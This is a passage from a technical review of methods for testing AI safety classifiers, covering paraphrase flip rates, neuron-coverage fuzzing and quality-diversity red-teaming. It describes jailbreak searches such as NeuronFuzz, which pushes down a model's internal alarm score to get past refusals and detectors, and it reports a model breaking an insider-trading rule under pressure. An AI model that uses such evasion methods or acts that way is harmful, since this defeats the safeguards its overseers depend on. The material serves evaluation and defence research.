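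After consistency training, calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved for some models and worsened for others. If a model is 90% confident about a group of texts but right about only 80% of them, its calibration error on that group is 0.10. The average error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for the smaller Llama Guard, from 0.256 to 0.183 for the larger one, and slightly for both versions of ShieldGemma. It rose from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller Granite model and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger one.

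### How strong the evidence is

The flip rates for confidently unsafe replies probably come from very few texts. Pinneri and Louizos do not give group sizes, but the simplest fractions that match three of the rates are 3 of 5 (60.00%), 5 of 14 (35.71%) and 17 of 32 (53.12%). Larger groups could give the same percentages, but if the 60.00% rate is 3 of 5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. By contrast, the same model's rate of 0.06% for confidently safe replies requires more than 1,500 texts.

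The summary flip rate is the unweighted average of the rates in the three groups, so a handful of unsafe replies can count as much as 1,500 safe ones. The rate can also fall without any verdict changing. The researchers tried temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, which divides the sum z behind each score by a constant and never moves a score across 0.5. For the smaller ShieldGemma the constant was 5, which turns a score of 0.98 into 0.69, moving it from the confidently safe group to the ambiguous one. Adding many such texts, whose verdicts rarely flip, lowered the flip rate in the ambiguous group from 51% to 3%. The summary rate fell from 35.0% to 1.0%.

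Splitting the replies at the threshold avoids this problem. The first two columns of the next table show the flip rates for originals on each side of 0.5, before and after retraining. The third column covers confidently safe originals reworded in styles the models had not seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Original rated unsafe | Original rated safe | Confidently safe, unseen styles | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
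|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 13.3% → 17.0% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 49.4% → 30.3% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 18.9% → 26.9% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 11.5% → 10.2% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
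| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 9.7% → 4.0% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

Retraining reduced flips among replies originally rated unsafe in all six models, but increased flips among those rated safe in five. The increases are small in percentage points, but they apply to a much larger group. For example, with 50 replies rated unsafe and 1,500 rated safe, the average rates in the table would give 58 replies with a flip before retraining and 62 after, if the groups stayed the same size. In unseen styles, flips among confidently safe replies rose for three of the six models, including both versions of Llama Guard.

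Both versions of ShieldGemma were right less than half the time before and after retraining, so their greater consistency is of little use. For the other models, part of the accuracy gain might come from stricter scoring overall, which an owner could also get by moving the threshold. One of the paper's examples, a sexist remark about women and computer science, fell from 0.94 to 0.44 after the larger Llama Guard was retrained. Pinneri and Louizos did not compare retraining with moving the threshold.

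Some of the rewordings probably changed the meaning. When the researchers tested Qwen on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. Qwen may be more precise on the rewordings, since most of them are meant to match, but the printed examples include a doubtful pair. The larger Llama Guard, whose higher scores mean safer, gave "Don't let anyone in" 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a different verdict could be reasonable. After retraining, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, and both sentences counted as unsafe. If the guard was right to distinguish them, retraining made it too insensitive to differences in meaning. The study includes no edits that should change the verdict, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

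### More rewordings, more flips

The label flip rate rises with the number of rewordings. If each has an independent probability p of changing the verdict, the probability that at least one of n does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of changing the classifier's score, the chance that at least one changes it is 5% for one rewording, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Two studies that use different numbers of rewordings can therefore report very different rates for the same classifier.

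Real rewordings are not independent. If the same 5% of texts flipped under every rewording, the label flip rate would stay at 5% however many rewordings the tester tried. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) provides a case between independence and complete overlap. It tested three small additions to chatbot replies and recorded whether each made a guard model relabel the reply as a refusal. For every guard, the share of replies that flipped under at least one addition was higher than the average share for a single addition, so the three additions did not all flip the same replies.

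Some flips are also random, because many guards are language models that can give different verdicts on the same text. If an unchanged text has a 1% chance of a different verdict each time, ten repeats will produce at least one flip in almost 10% of cases. Testers should therefore report the flip rate per rewording and the number of rewordings, and measure how often the verdict changes for unchanged text.

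Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, made this comparison for eight automatic judges of chatbot replies. They added one of nine fixed texts before or after an otherwise unchanged reply. One judge, DeepSeek, gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of replies with no added text. This was a higher rate than any addition produced, so its changed verdicts are not evidence that wording affects it. But one addition changed Llama Guard 4's verdict to "safe" on 34 of the 277 harmful replies it had correctly flagged. Almost all of these errors recurred on three repeats, so they were not random.

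Sensitivity to the additions varied widely between judges. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model from OpenAI, no addition flipped more than 1.2% of correct verdicts, which is below the model's random variation of 1.5%. The worst addition for GPT-4o-mini flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts with one set of grading instructions but 1.7% with another. Some additions made new claims, which arguably changed the meaning. Those that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts in the two most affected judges.

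### Newer guards and larger changes

Developers and researchers now use metamorphic tests on many kinds of AI systems. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual benchmark with seven rules for the safety behaviour of language models. For guard models, the newest evidence suggests ordinary rewording matters less than the earlier flip rates imply.

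In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that approve or block each action of an AI agent. They changed only the user's request and kept the agent's actions and the correct labels the same. The test covered 58 requests and 1,220 actions. Each request had six English rewordings, translations into up to five languages, and a control version that changed only the spacing.

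General-purpose models changed their verdicts on English rewordings at most 1.4 percentage points more often than on the control. For guards built for agents, the difference was up to 3.5 points. Translation had a larger effect, especially into languages with less training data. ShieldAgent, one of the guards built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% on the control.

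These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Pinneri and Louizos, who counted a reply if any of several rewordings flipped it and did not subtract random variation. They also reworded the text that the guard was judging, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only a request that accompanied it.

The best guard in the agent test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was almost unaffected by changes to the request. But its verdict also stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons where the researchers removed the request. Its stability therefore does not show that it understood the rewordings. A tester would need pairs in which the request determines the right verdict to find out whether the guard uses the request when it should. For example, one request could authorise a payment and the other forbid it.

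An average flip rate can also hide a large change on a single request. On Turkish requests, the specialised guard TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts overall. But on one request, for a hotel recommendation in Paris, it went from blocking 12% of actions to blocking 92%. A tester should therefore list the flip rate for each request as well as the average.

Rewordings that change how openly a request states its purpose have much larger effects. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness, and language models and people checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the most direct versions and 15% of the least direct, while gpt-oss-safeguard-120B flagged 76% and 59%.

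A lower threshold would catch more of the indirect requests, but it would not reliably separate them from harmless prompts. For the least direct versions, Llama Guard 3 scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless prompt only 70% of the time.

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request. The retrained guard caught 98% of the requests that the main model would have answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests at several levels of directness reduced these false alarms, and the final version caught 89%. Unlike Pinneri and Louizos's training, this training uses a label for every text, so the guard learns which differences should change the score and which to ignore.

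### The risk of one fixed wording

A test that uses only one wording of each prompt can mislead even if its labels are correct. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave language models requests that could have a harmful or a legitimate use, each reworded five ways. On average, all five replies were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For 25%, the result depended on the wording, so a test with a single version would have recorded a pass or a failure more or less by chance.

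Published prompts carry a further risk, because they can end up in the training data of later models. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues introduced a scenario in which a language model acting as a stock trader is under pressure to break a rule against using inside information. A January 2026 experiment ran 200 rewordings of this prompt 100 times each on several models. Llama 3.3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke it with any version.

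The experimenters suspect newer models learned a specific response to the published prompt. Length is another possible explanation, since rewordings about as long as the original also led to more violations. Either way, a tester using only the original wording would have greatly overestimated how often Llama 3.3 breaks the rule.

These experiments tested language models' behavior rather than classifiers' scores, but the same risk probably applies to guard models, which are often fine-tuned language models and may have been trained on public safety benchmarks. An owner can check for it by writing new versions of the published prompts, keeping them private, and comparing the guard's scores on the two sets.

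## Using neuron coverage to guide the search

Small edits and rewordings stay close to the original text, so a tester who wants very different prompts with the same score has to generate many candidates and choose which to keep. The score cannot guide that choice because it is the same for all the prompts the tester wants. Software testers have a similar problem when most of their inputs produce the same uneventful result, and they solve it by recording what happens inside the program.

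### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records which branches of the code each input reaches. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as whether a date is 29 February. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

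1. Start with a few ordinary inputs.
2. Choose one and change it.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record the branches it reaches.
4. Report the input if the program fails. If it reached a new branch, keep it for further changes.
5. Repeat from the second step.

*Fuzzing the brain* (2025) applies the method to devices that stimulate the nervous system. Its rule is to keep a changed input x′ if Cov(S ∪ {x′}) > Cov(S), where S is the set of inputs kept so far.

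The rule helps because it preserves partial progress. Suppose a program crashes only on the word DATE and checks the four letters one at a time. Guessing four-letter strings at random would take about 457,000 attempts on average. A fuzzer that changes one random letter at a time needs only about 400, because each time it gets the next letter right, the program reaches a new branch and the fuzzer keeps that string.

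### From branches to units

A neural network has few branches to count. The same code multiplies and adds numbers for every prompt, so a single prompt can run almost all of it. What differs between prompts is the activity of the network's units, the many numbers it computes on the way to its output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of units that a set of tests has activated beyond a chosen level. For a set of tests T and a level t,

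NC(T) = (number of units whose activity exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (total number of units)

In three digit classifiers, the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units.

Coverage can distinguish between prompts that receive the same score. Suppose, for example, that a classifier has four units and computes its score by adding up their activity, subtracting 2 and applying the sigmoid function. The level t is 0.5, and earlier tests have activated units 1 and 2, so coverage is 50%.

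| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Score | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 50% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 75% |

Each prompt's activity adds up to 1.6, so all three have the same score. Only C activates a new unit, so a tester who kept only prompts that score about 0.40 and raise coverage would keep C and discard A and B.

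Unit 4 might respond to a kind of threat that the earlier tests lacked, or to quotation marks. Coverage gives the tester a reason to look at C, but someone still has to judge whether C's score is correct.

The choice also depends on the level. With t at 0.05 and the same starting coverage, A would add unit 3, B would add unit 4, and C would add nothing. A low level can make coverage useless as a guide because a few tests will activate nearly every unit. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after that point.

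Researchers have proposed finer measures to avoid this problem. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines several of those in the table, and later studies of language models use them all.

| Criterion | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A unit exceeds a fixed level for the first time |
| k-multisection coverage | A unit's activity falls in a new interval, after the tester divides its range in the training data into k intervals |
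| Boundary coverage | A unit goes above or below its range in the training data |
| Strong activation coverage | A unit goes above that range |
| Top-k coverage | A unit is among the k most active in its layer for the first time |
| Top-k patterns | A new combination of units is the most active |
| TensorFuzz coverage | A layer's overall activity is far enough from earlier cases to form a new cluster |
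| NLC | The units in a layer vary more, separately or together, across the tests |
| Causal coverage | The tests reveal more of the causal connections between units |

### Early doubts

Researchers use all these measures in the hope that tests with higher coverage find more errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on eight networks that classify images or steer a car. They modified two standard attack algorithms so that the altered images would also raise coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images.

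Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative one in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 1 strong positive correlation and 44 negative ones. It often made the network's predictions less evenly spread across the possible answers. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, since a search can raise it by producing strange images, but they do not conclude that coverage is useless.

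*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) had already questioned earlier studies that credited high coverage with finding errors. Those studies had usually generated their tests with methods designed to cause errors, and Li, Ma and colleagues argue that these methods, rather than the coverage, probably explain the results. A fair test therefore has to compare a search that uses coverage with an otherwise identical one that does not.

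### Refusals and classifier scores

A chatbot's defences against harmful requests can fail in two places. The language model may answer a request that it should refuse, or a separate safety classifier may score the request too low. These errors can occur separately, since the model can refuse a prompt that the classifier missed or answer one that the classifier would have flagged.

The published evidence on coverage and harmful prompts mostly concerns refusals and comes from studies of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. Other studies measure the errors of ordinary text classifiers, such as those that sort news by topic. None of the studies described here measures the errors of a separate safety classifier, although its owner could record its units' activity in the same way.

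### Coverage and jailbreak prompts

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested four language models: OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. OPT and Pythia had no safety training. They had to leave out criteria that require the range of each unit's activity over the whole training set, because storing the internal activity for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

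They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 prompts of one of three kinds: paraphrases of prompts already in the set, plainly worded harmful requests, or jailbreak prompts. The table shows the average growth over the four models for the attention layers only, which are the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens.

| Criterion | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
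|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Simple neuron coverage did well on this test. Adding paraphrases raised it little, while adding jailbreak prompts raised it about five times as much. Top-k patterns did not separate the two because almost every prompt formed its own pattern, so adding 500 of either to the original 1,500 prompts raised the count by about a third. NLC was erratic, and its growth for jailbreak prompts ranged from 5% in Llama to 109% in OPT.

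The results also depended on where the researchers measured coverage. In the MLP layers, which process each token separately, jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage by only 3.0%. Coverage distinguished the kinds of prompt best at the last token of the prompt, and in the larger models the difference shrank during the reply.

The experiment lacks an important control because Zhou and colleagues did not add 500 new ordinary prompts on unfamiliar subjects. Paraphrases are near-copies by design, while jailbreak prompts often have unusual formats and instructions, so the larger growth could reflect the jailbreak prompts' novelty rather than their danger.

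*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for that explanation. It started with harmful prompts instead of ordinary ones, tested Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 with the same five criteria, and averaged the growth in coverage. On prompts from the SorryBench benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised coverage by 21.6%. The same number of new harmful prompts raised it by 8.7%, and successful jailbreak prompts by 9.6%. On a second benchmark, harmless prompts raised coverage by 43.3%. In both studies, coverage grew most when the added prompts were least like those already in the set.

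Wei and colleagues regard this as a fault and propose a replacement. They use 100 harmful prompts to find the 64 directions in the model's internal activity along which those prompts differ most, then measure how well a test set covers these directions. On SorryBench, adding harmless prompts raised the new measure by only 0.8%. That suits a search for requests that a model should refuse, but it would be less useful to a classifier's owner. False alarms are errors on harmless prompts, and a measure that barely changes when such prompts are added would do little to help find those errors.

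Neuron coverage's sensitivity to novelty is useful when searching for prompts that receive the same score, because the tester wants those prompts to vary. However, new formats and languages raise coverage as readily as new meanings do.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small trial in which coverage guided the search. They began with five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, had GPT-4 generate variants over five rounds, and chose which variants to develop further either by coverage or at random. Each method produced 250 prompts. By the fifth round, the number of successful prompts had reached 32 with coverage and 12 with random choice. Li, Ma and colleagues' criticism makes this kind of comparison necessary, but the result is preliminary because the trial used only one model and five starting prompts.

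Zhou and colleagues also used activity patterns to detect jailbreak prompts. They trained a small network on the number of active units in each part of a model, and its accuracy averaged 93.6% across three models. It was less reliable on unfamiliar harmless text. With Pythia, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the ordinary factual questions in TruthfulQA, which was not in its training data.

### Errors, diversity and fairness in transformers

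*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of coverage on text. The researchers studied models of all three main transformer designs and mainly reported results for BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The models classified news, judged the sentiment of reviews, recognised equivalent questions, decided whether one sentence follows from another, translated and summarised. The researchers used seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causal coverage, NLC, and NLC+, a version of NLC that ignores texts that would lower the score.

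They first tested whether coverage responds to errors. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes left the model's answer the same, and others made it wrong. Adding either kind of changed text to the originals raised coverage. In BERT-type models, boundary coverage rose by 19.8 percentage points with the texts that caused errors and 19.3 with the harmless changes. In T5-type models, it rose by 19.9 and 20.8 points, respectively.

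Ren and colleagues report an average of 0.32% extra coverage from errors, but the averages in their table differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant over five repeats for several criteria, so it is probably real. However, it is far too small for a tester to infer from a rise in coverage that a text has caused an error.

Some coverage measures could not increase. With a level of 0.25, the original texts had already activated every unit in BERT. An owner who wants to use neuron coverage should first check that the existing tests leave some units inactive.

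Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. The researchers compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few of them. A good measure should rank the originals highest, then a large set of altered texts, then a smaller one. The criteria gave this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. Boundary, strong activation and causal coverage gave it every time, while NLC and NLC+ accounted for 6 of the 11 failures.

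They also tested sample fairness, their term for how evenly a test set represents the possible categories. One set had 2,500 texts from a single category, another had 5,000 from that category, and a third had 2,500 from each of two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases, so adding 2,500 texts from a second category usually raised coverage more than adding 2,500 from the first. In BERT, with a level of 0.75, neuron coverage was 59.0% for the first set, 67.5% for the second and 83.0% for the third.

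The last experiment tested whether coverage helps a search find errors. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered versions by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided searches kept the altered texts that raised coverage, then altered those texts again.

| Guidance | Altered texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
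| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone made no detectable difference, since chance could easily produce a gap of 15. The three criteria together found 29% more errors than the unguided search. The computation took about four and a half minutes for classification, but more than two hours for translation and summarising.

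Part of the gain may come from repeated editing rather than from coverage. A guided search edits each text it keeps again, while the unguided search, as Ren and colleagues describe it, edits the original texts. A text edited several times is more likely to change the model's answer and to have changed in meaning. A control search that kept edited texts at random would separate the two explanations.

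The count also doesn't show how many separate blind spots were found, since hundreds of the 2,045 errors could come from one weakness. Every error in this experiment is a case of over-sensitivity, where the answer changes after an edit that is supposed to preserve the meaning. A same-score search looks mainly for under-sensitivity, where the meaning changes and the score does not. To test whether coverage helps with that search, an owner could collect 1,000 prompts with nearly the same score, choose 100 by coverage and 100 at random, and have people label both groups. If coverage helps, the group chosen by coverage should contain more wrong verdicts or more kinds of them.

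### A continuous signal in NeuronFuzz

In NeuronFuzz, Xu and colleagues kept the fuzzing cycle but replaced coverage with an alarm score between 0 and 1 for each candidate prompt, based on the activity of selected units. Other searches for jailbreak prompts usually use only whether the model refused. When a model refuses nearly everything, almost all candidates get the same result, which leaves no basis for choosing among them.

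To select the units, the researchers compared harmful and harmless requests presented in the same formats, so that format could not distinguish the two groups. They repeated the selection on 100 random samples of the data and kept the units that were consistently more active for harmful requests. A simple classifier combines the activity of these units into the alarm score. Unlike ordinary coverage, which counts the distinct units a test set has activated, the alarm score measures how strongly one prompt activates a fixed group of units. The search tries to lower this score.

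Prompts with higher alarm scores tended to succeed less often. On three models, the researchers sorted 4,000 harmful prompts into ten groups by alarm score and measured how often each group succeeded. The rank correlation between alarm score and success rate ranged from −0.93 to −0.98. The model computes the score before it writes a reply, which saves time.

NeuronFuzz found a successful prompt for all 100 harmful questions on three of five open models. It succeeded for 76% of the questions on Gemma-4-E4B and 96% on GPT-OSS-20B, where the best of four existing methods reached 49% and 48%. A separate experiment on GPT-OSS-20B measured how much the continuous score helps. When the search chose at random which words to change, it succeeded for 21% of questions with the continuous score and 4% with only a record of success or failure. The full method, which also uses the score to decide where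 to make changes, reached 99%.

These figures measure how often a language model fails to refuse. The study used two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, only to judge the replies, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. If both guards misjudged a reply in the same way, the study would have recorded the wrong judgment.

The alarm score is a kind of safety classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Plain harmful requests scored close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0, while successful jailbreak prompts averaged between 0.49 and 0.63. Xu and colleagues therefore built a detector that flags prompts with middling scores. On three models, it caught an average of 87.9% of successful jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of the other prompts, which included harmless requests and failed jailbreaks. They tested it on jailbreak prompts in existing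 formats, but not on prompts that NeuronFuzz had optimised. NeuronFuzz's search pushes the alarm score down, so its prompts may score in the same range as harmless requests, where the detector would miss them.

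## Archives that keep one prompt for each kind

Neuron coverage rewards a prompt for any new activity inside the network, whether it comes from a new subject or just an unusual layout. A tester who knows which differences matter can instead use them to define kinds of prompts in advance, then keep the best prompt found of each kind. Researchers call this quality-diversity search.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

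Most quality-diversity work on prompts builds on MAP-Elites, a method that Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is robot design, where an engineer may want the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight, not just the fastest overall. For prompts, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of quality, such as how far the classifier's score is from the correct label.
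2. Choose descriptors, which are the features that define a kind of prompt, such as topic and style. Divide each descriptor into categories. Every combination of categories is one cell of a grid, the archive.
3. Write some starting prompts and put each in its cell.
4. Pick a stored prompt at random and alter it, for example by having a language model rewrite it.
5. Find the new prompt's cell and measure its quality. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the prompt already there, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
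6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

Each prompt competes only with others of its own kind. If the search finds large errors on medical prompts and a small one on a chess prompt, it keeps the medical prompt with the largest error and the chess prompt. A search for the largest errors overall would drop the chess prompt and tend to end with many variants of one successful prompt.

Variety also helps the search, because a prompt in one cell can be a good starting point for finding a prompt in another. Mouret and Clune tested this on the design of small neural networks. Over 20 runs, with the same number of evaluations for each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better designs, than random sampling, an ordinary search for quality or an earlier method that rewards novelty. When they traced the ancestry of four of the best designs, they found long routes through many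 parts of the grid.

As Mouret and Clune point out, a cell in the archive may stay empty because no prompt of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. A tester should therefore treat an empty cell as untested.

### Archive coverage and QD-Score

Two numbers usually summarise an archive. **Archive coverage** is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and **QD-Score** is the total quality of the stored prompts. If B is the set of cells, R the set of stored prompts and q(x) the quality of prompt x, then

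coverage = |R| / |B| and QD-Score = Σ q(x), summed over every x in R

Suppose a tester is looking for false alarms and uses only harmless prompts. The quality of a prompt is then simply the classifier's harm score. After a short search, a grid of three topics and three styles might look like this:

| | Question | Story | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Chess | 0.20 | 0.70 | empty |
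| Medicine | 0.45 | empty | 0.80 |

Seven of the nine cells contain a prompt, so coverage is 78%. The seven scores add up to 3.20, out of a possible 9.

Neither the QD-Score nor coverage measures how many errors the classifier makes. A chess story that scores 0.75 would replace the one at 0.70 and raise the QD-Score to 3.25. Adding a medical story that scores 0.05 instead would also raise the QD-Score to 3.25, and coverage to 89%, even though the classifier judged that story correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, only three of the nine cells contain a false alarm.

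Two of the three false alarms are sets of instructions, which hints that the classifier tends to misjudge harmless instructions. But each cell holds only one prompt, so the tester would have to write more harmless instructions to find out.

Both numbers also depend on where the tester sets the boundaries between cells. If length is a descriptor and one cell ends at 50 words, prompts of 49 and 51 words fill two cells, while prompts of 51 and 99 words may fall in the same cell, which keeps only one of them. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed measures that avoid dividing the descriptors into cells.

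### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) brought quality-diversity search to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. They searched for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe replies and used safety classifiers only as judges, so their results describe failures of chatbots. Their grid had one cell for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of request. In each of 2,000 rounds, one language model rewrote a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, the chatbot replied, and a second language model judged whether this reply was less safe than the reply to the cell's current prompt.

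The final archives of 100 prompts succeeded about 92% of the time against two Llama models and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna. The researchers compared the method with two simpler searches, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse, which supports the idea that prompts are useful starting points for other cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method also helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

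The archive can contain near-copies, because one effective prompt may fit several cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded any rewrite too similar to the prompt it came from. Removing this filter raised success from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the average overlap in wording between stored prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. Red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also worried that a set with good coverage may consist of prompts that differ by only a few words.

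The labels on the cells may also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming puts each prompt in the cell that the rewriting model was told to aim for, without checking that it belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design partly because a model that sorted the prompts could make mistakes. As a result, the grid can be full even if some kinds of prompt are missing.

A search that keeps the prompts a judge rates highest will also collect the judge's mistakes. In a cybersecurity version of the experiment, an automatic judge counted every prompt in the final archives as a success, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the chatbot. Someone testing a safety classifier could use this effect to find the classifier's mistakes by making it the judge and restricting the search to harmless prompts, as in the cooking and chess example.

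### Diversity measured on the search's own grid

Later methods report much better coverage, but they usually measure it with the same descriptors that the search was rewarded for covering. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to write prompts for a grid of 14 harm categories and 11 styles. The reward was highest when a prompt succeeded and also matched the requested category and style. The table compares their results against Llama-3.1-8B with those of REINFORCE, which rewards success alone, and GFlowNets, which encourages general variety. All three methods used the same number of evaluations. The third column is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

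| Method | Coverage | QD-Score | Average quality per filled cell | QD-Score with styles relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 | 55.4 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 | 71.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 | 96.2 |

All three methods filled their cells with about equally effective prompts, so the new method's whole advantage on this model came from filling more cells. It was also the only method with a reward for filling those particular cells.

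Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They relabeled the style of every prompt using a language model that played no part in the training, and the new method still led on all three chatbots they tested. The result is therefore unlikely to have depended on the quirks of one judge. But the second judge chose from the same list of 11 styles, and the harm categories and quality scores stayed the same. A stricter test would count kinds of prompt that none of the methods was rewarded for producing.

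Wang and colleagues also ran Rainbow Teaming on their grid and used models to assign each prompt to a cell. It filled between 40% and 66% of the cells. Their version may differ from the original, but the gap suggests that many prompts do not match the kind the search was meant to produce.

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, dropped the rule of one prompt per cell. Their search stores every prompt that scores above 0.6 for quality and passes a similarity filter. After 1,000 rounds against one chatbot, it had stored about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, which had room for only 100. The two methods had similar diversity scores, but Dang and colleagues computed theirs for a version that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too long. It is therefore unknown whether the other 10,300 prompts add variety or repetition.

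*Manifold of Failure* (2026) is more informative about what the archive contributes, because it includes a search that used the same quality measure on random prompts. The random prompts had high average quality in the few cells they reached, so the archive's main contribution was coverage. Quality fell when the researchers replaced their measure of ten kinds of harm with the score of an ordinary toxicity classifier, which reliably detects only about half of them. When a classifier guides the search, the archive can miss the kinds of harm that the classifier misses.

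Two studies from June 2026 used grids based on a prompt's strategy and how its text is encoded. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, added length as a third descriptor and filled 36 of 216 cells, using 30 prompts in each of up to 30 rounds. The study did not compare its search with any other. Some of the empty cells were probably impossible to fill, since every prompt came from a template around the same placeholder request and could not take every length. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used harm category instead of length and ran the search three times per model. It used one language model as judge throughout, which keeps the scores consistent but provides no check on the judge's errors.

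In the clearest independent check of diversity, Shelar and Desell (November 2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replaced the grid with groups of similar prompts that form during the search. They measured a prompt's quality by the score OpenAI's moderation service gave the chatbot's reply, reduced by 15% for refusals. They tested four ways of forming groups and one search without groups, running each ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. They measured the variety of the 50 best prompts with a language model not used in the grouping. Variety declined during the search in all five versions, and no way of forming groups consistently slowed the decline.

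### Searching within a band of scores

All these searches push quality as high as possible, whereas a same-score search has to hold the score still. A tester can adapt the archive by changing two rules. The first admits a prompt only if its score lies within the family's tolerance. The second replaces quality with the distance to the nearest prompt already kept:

q(x) = min d(x, y), over every kept prompt y

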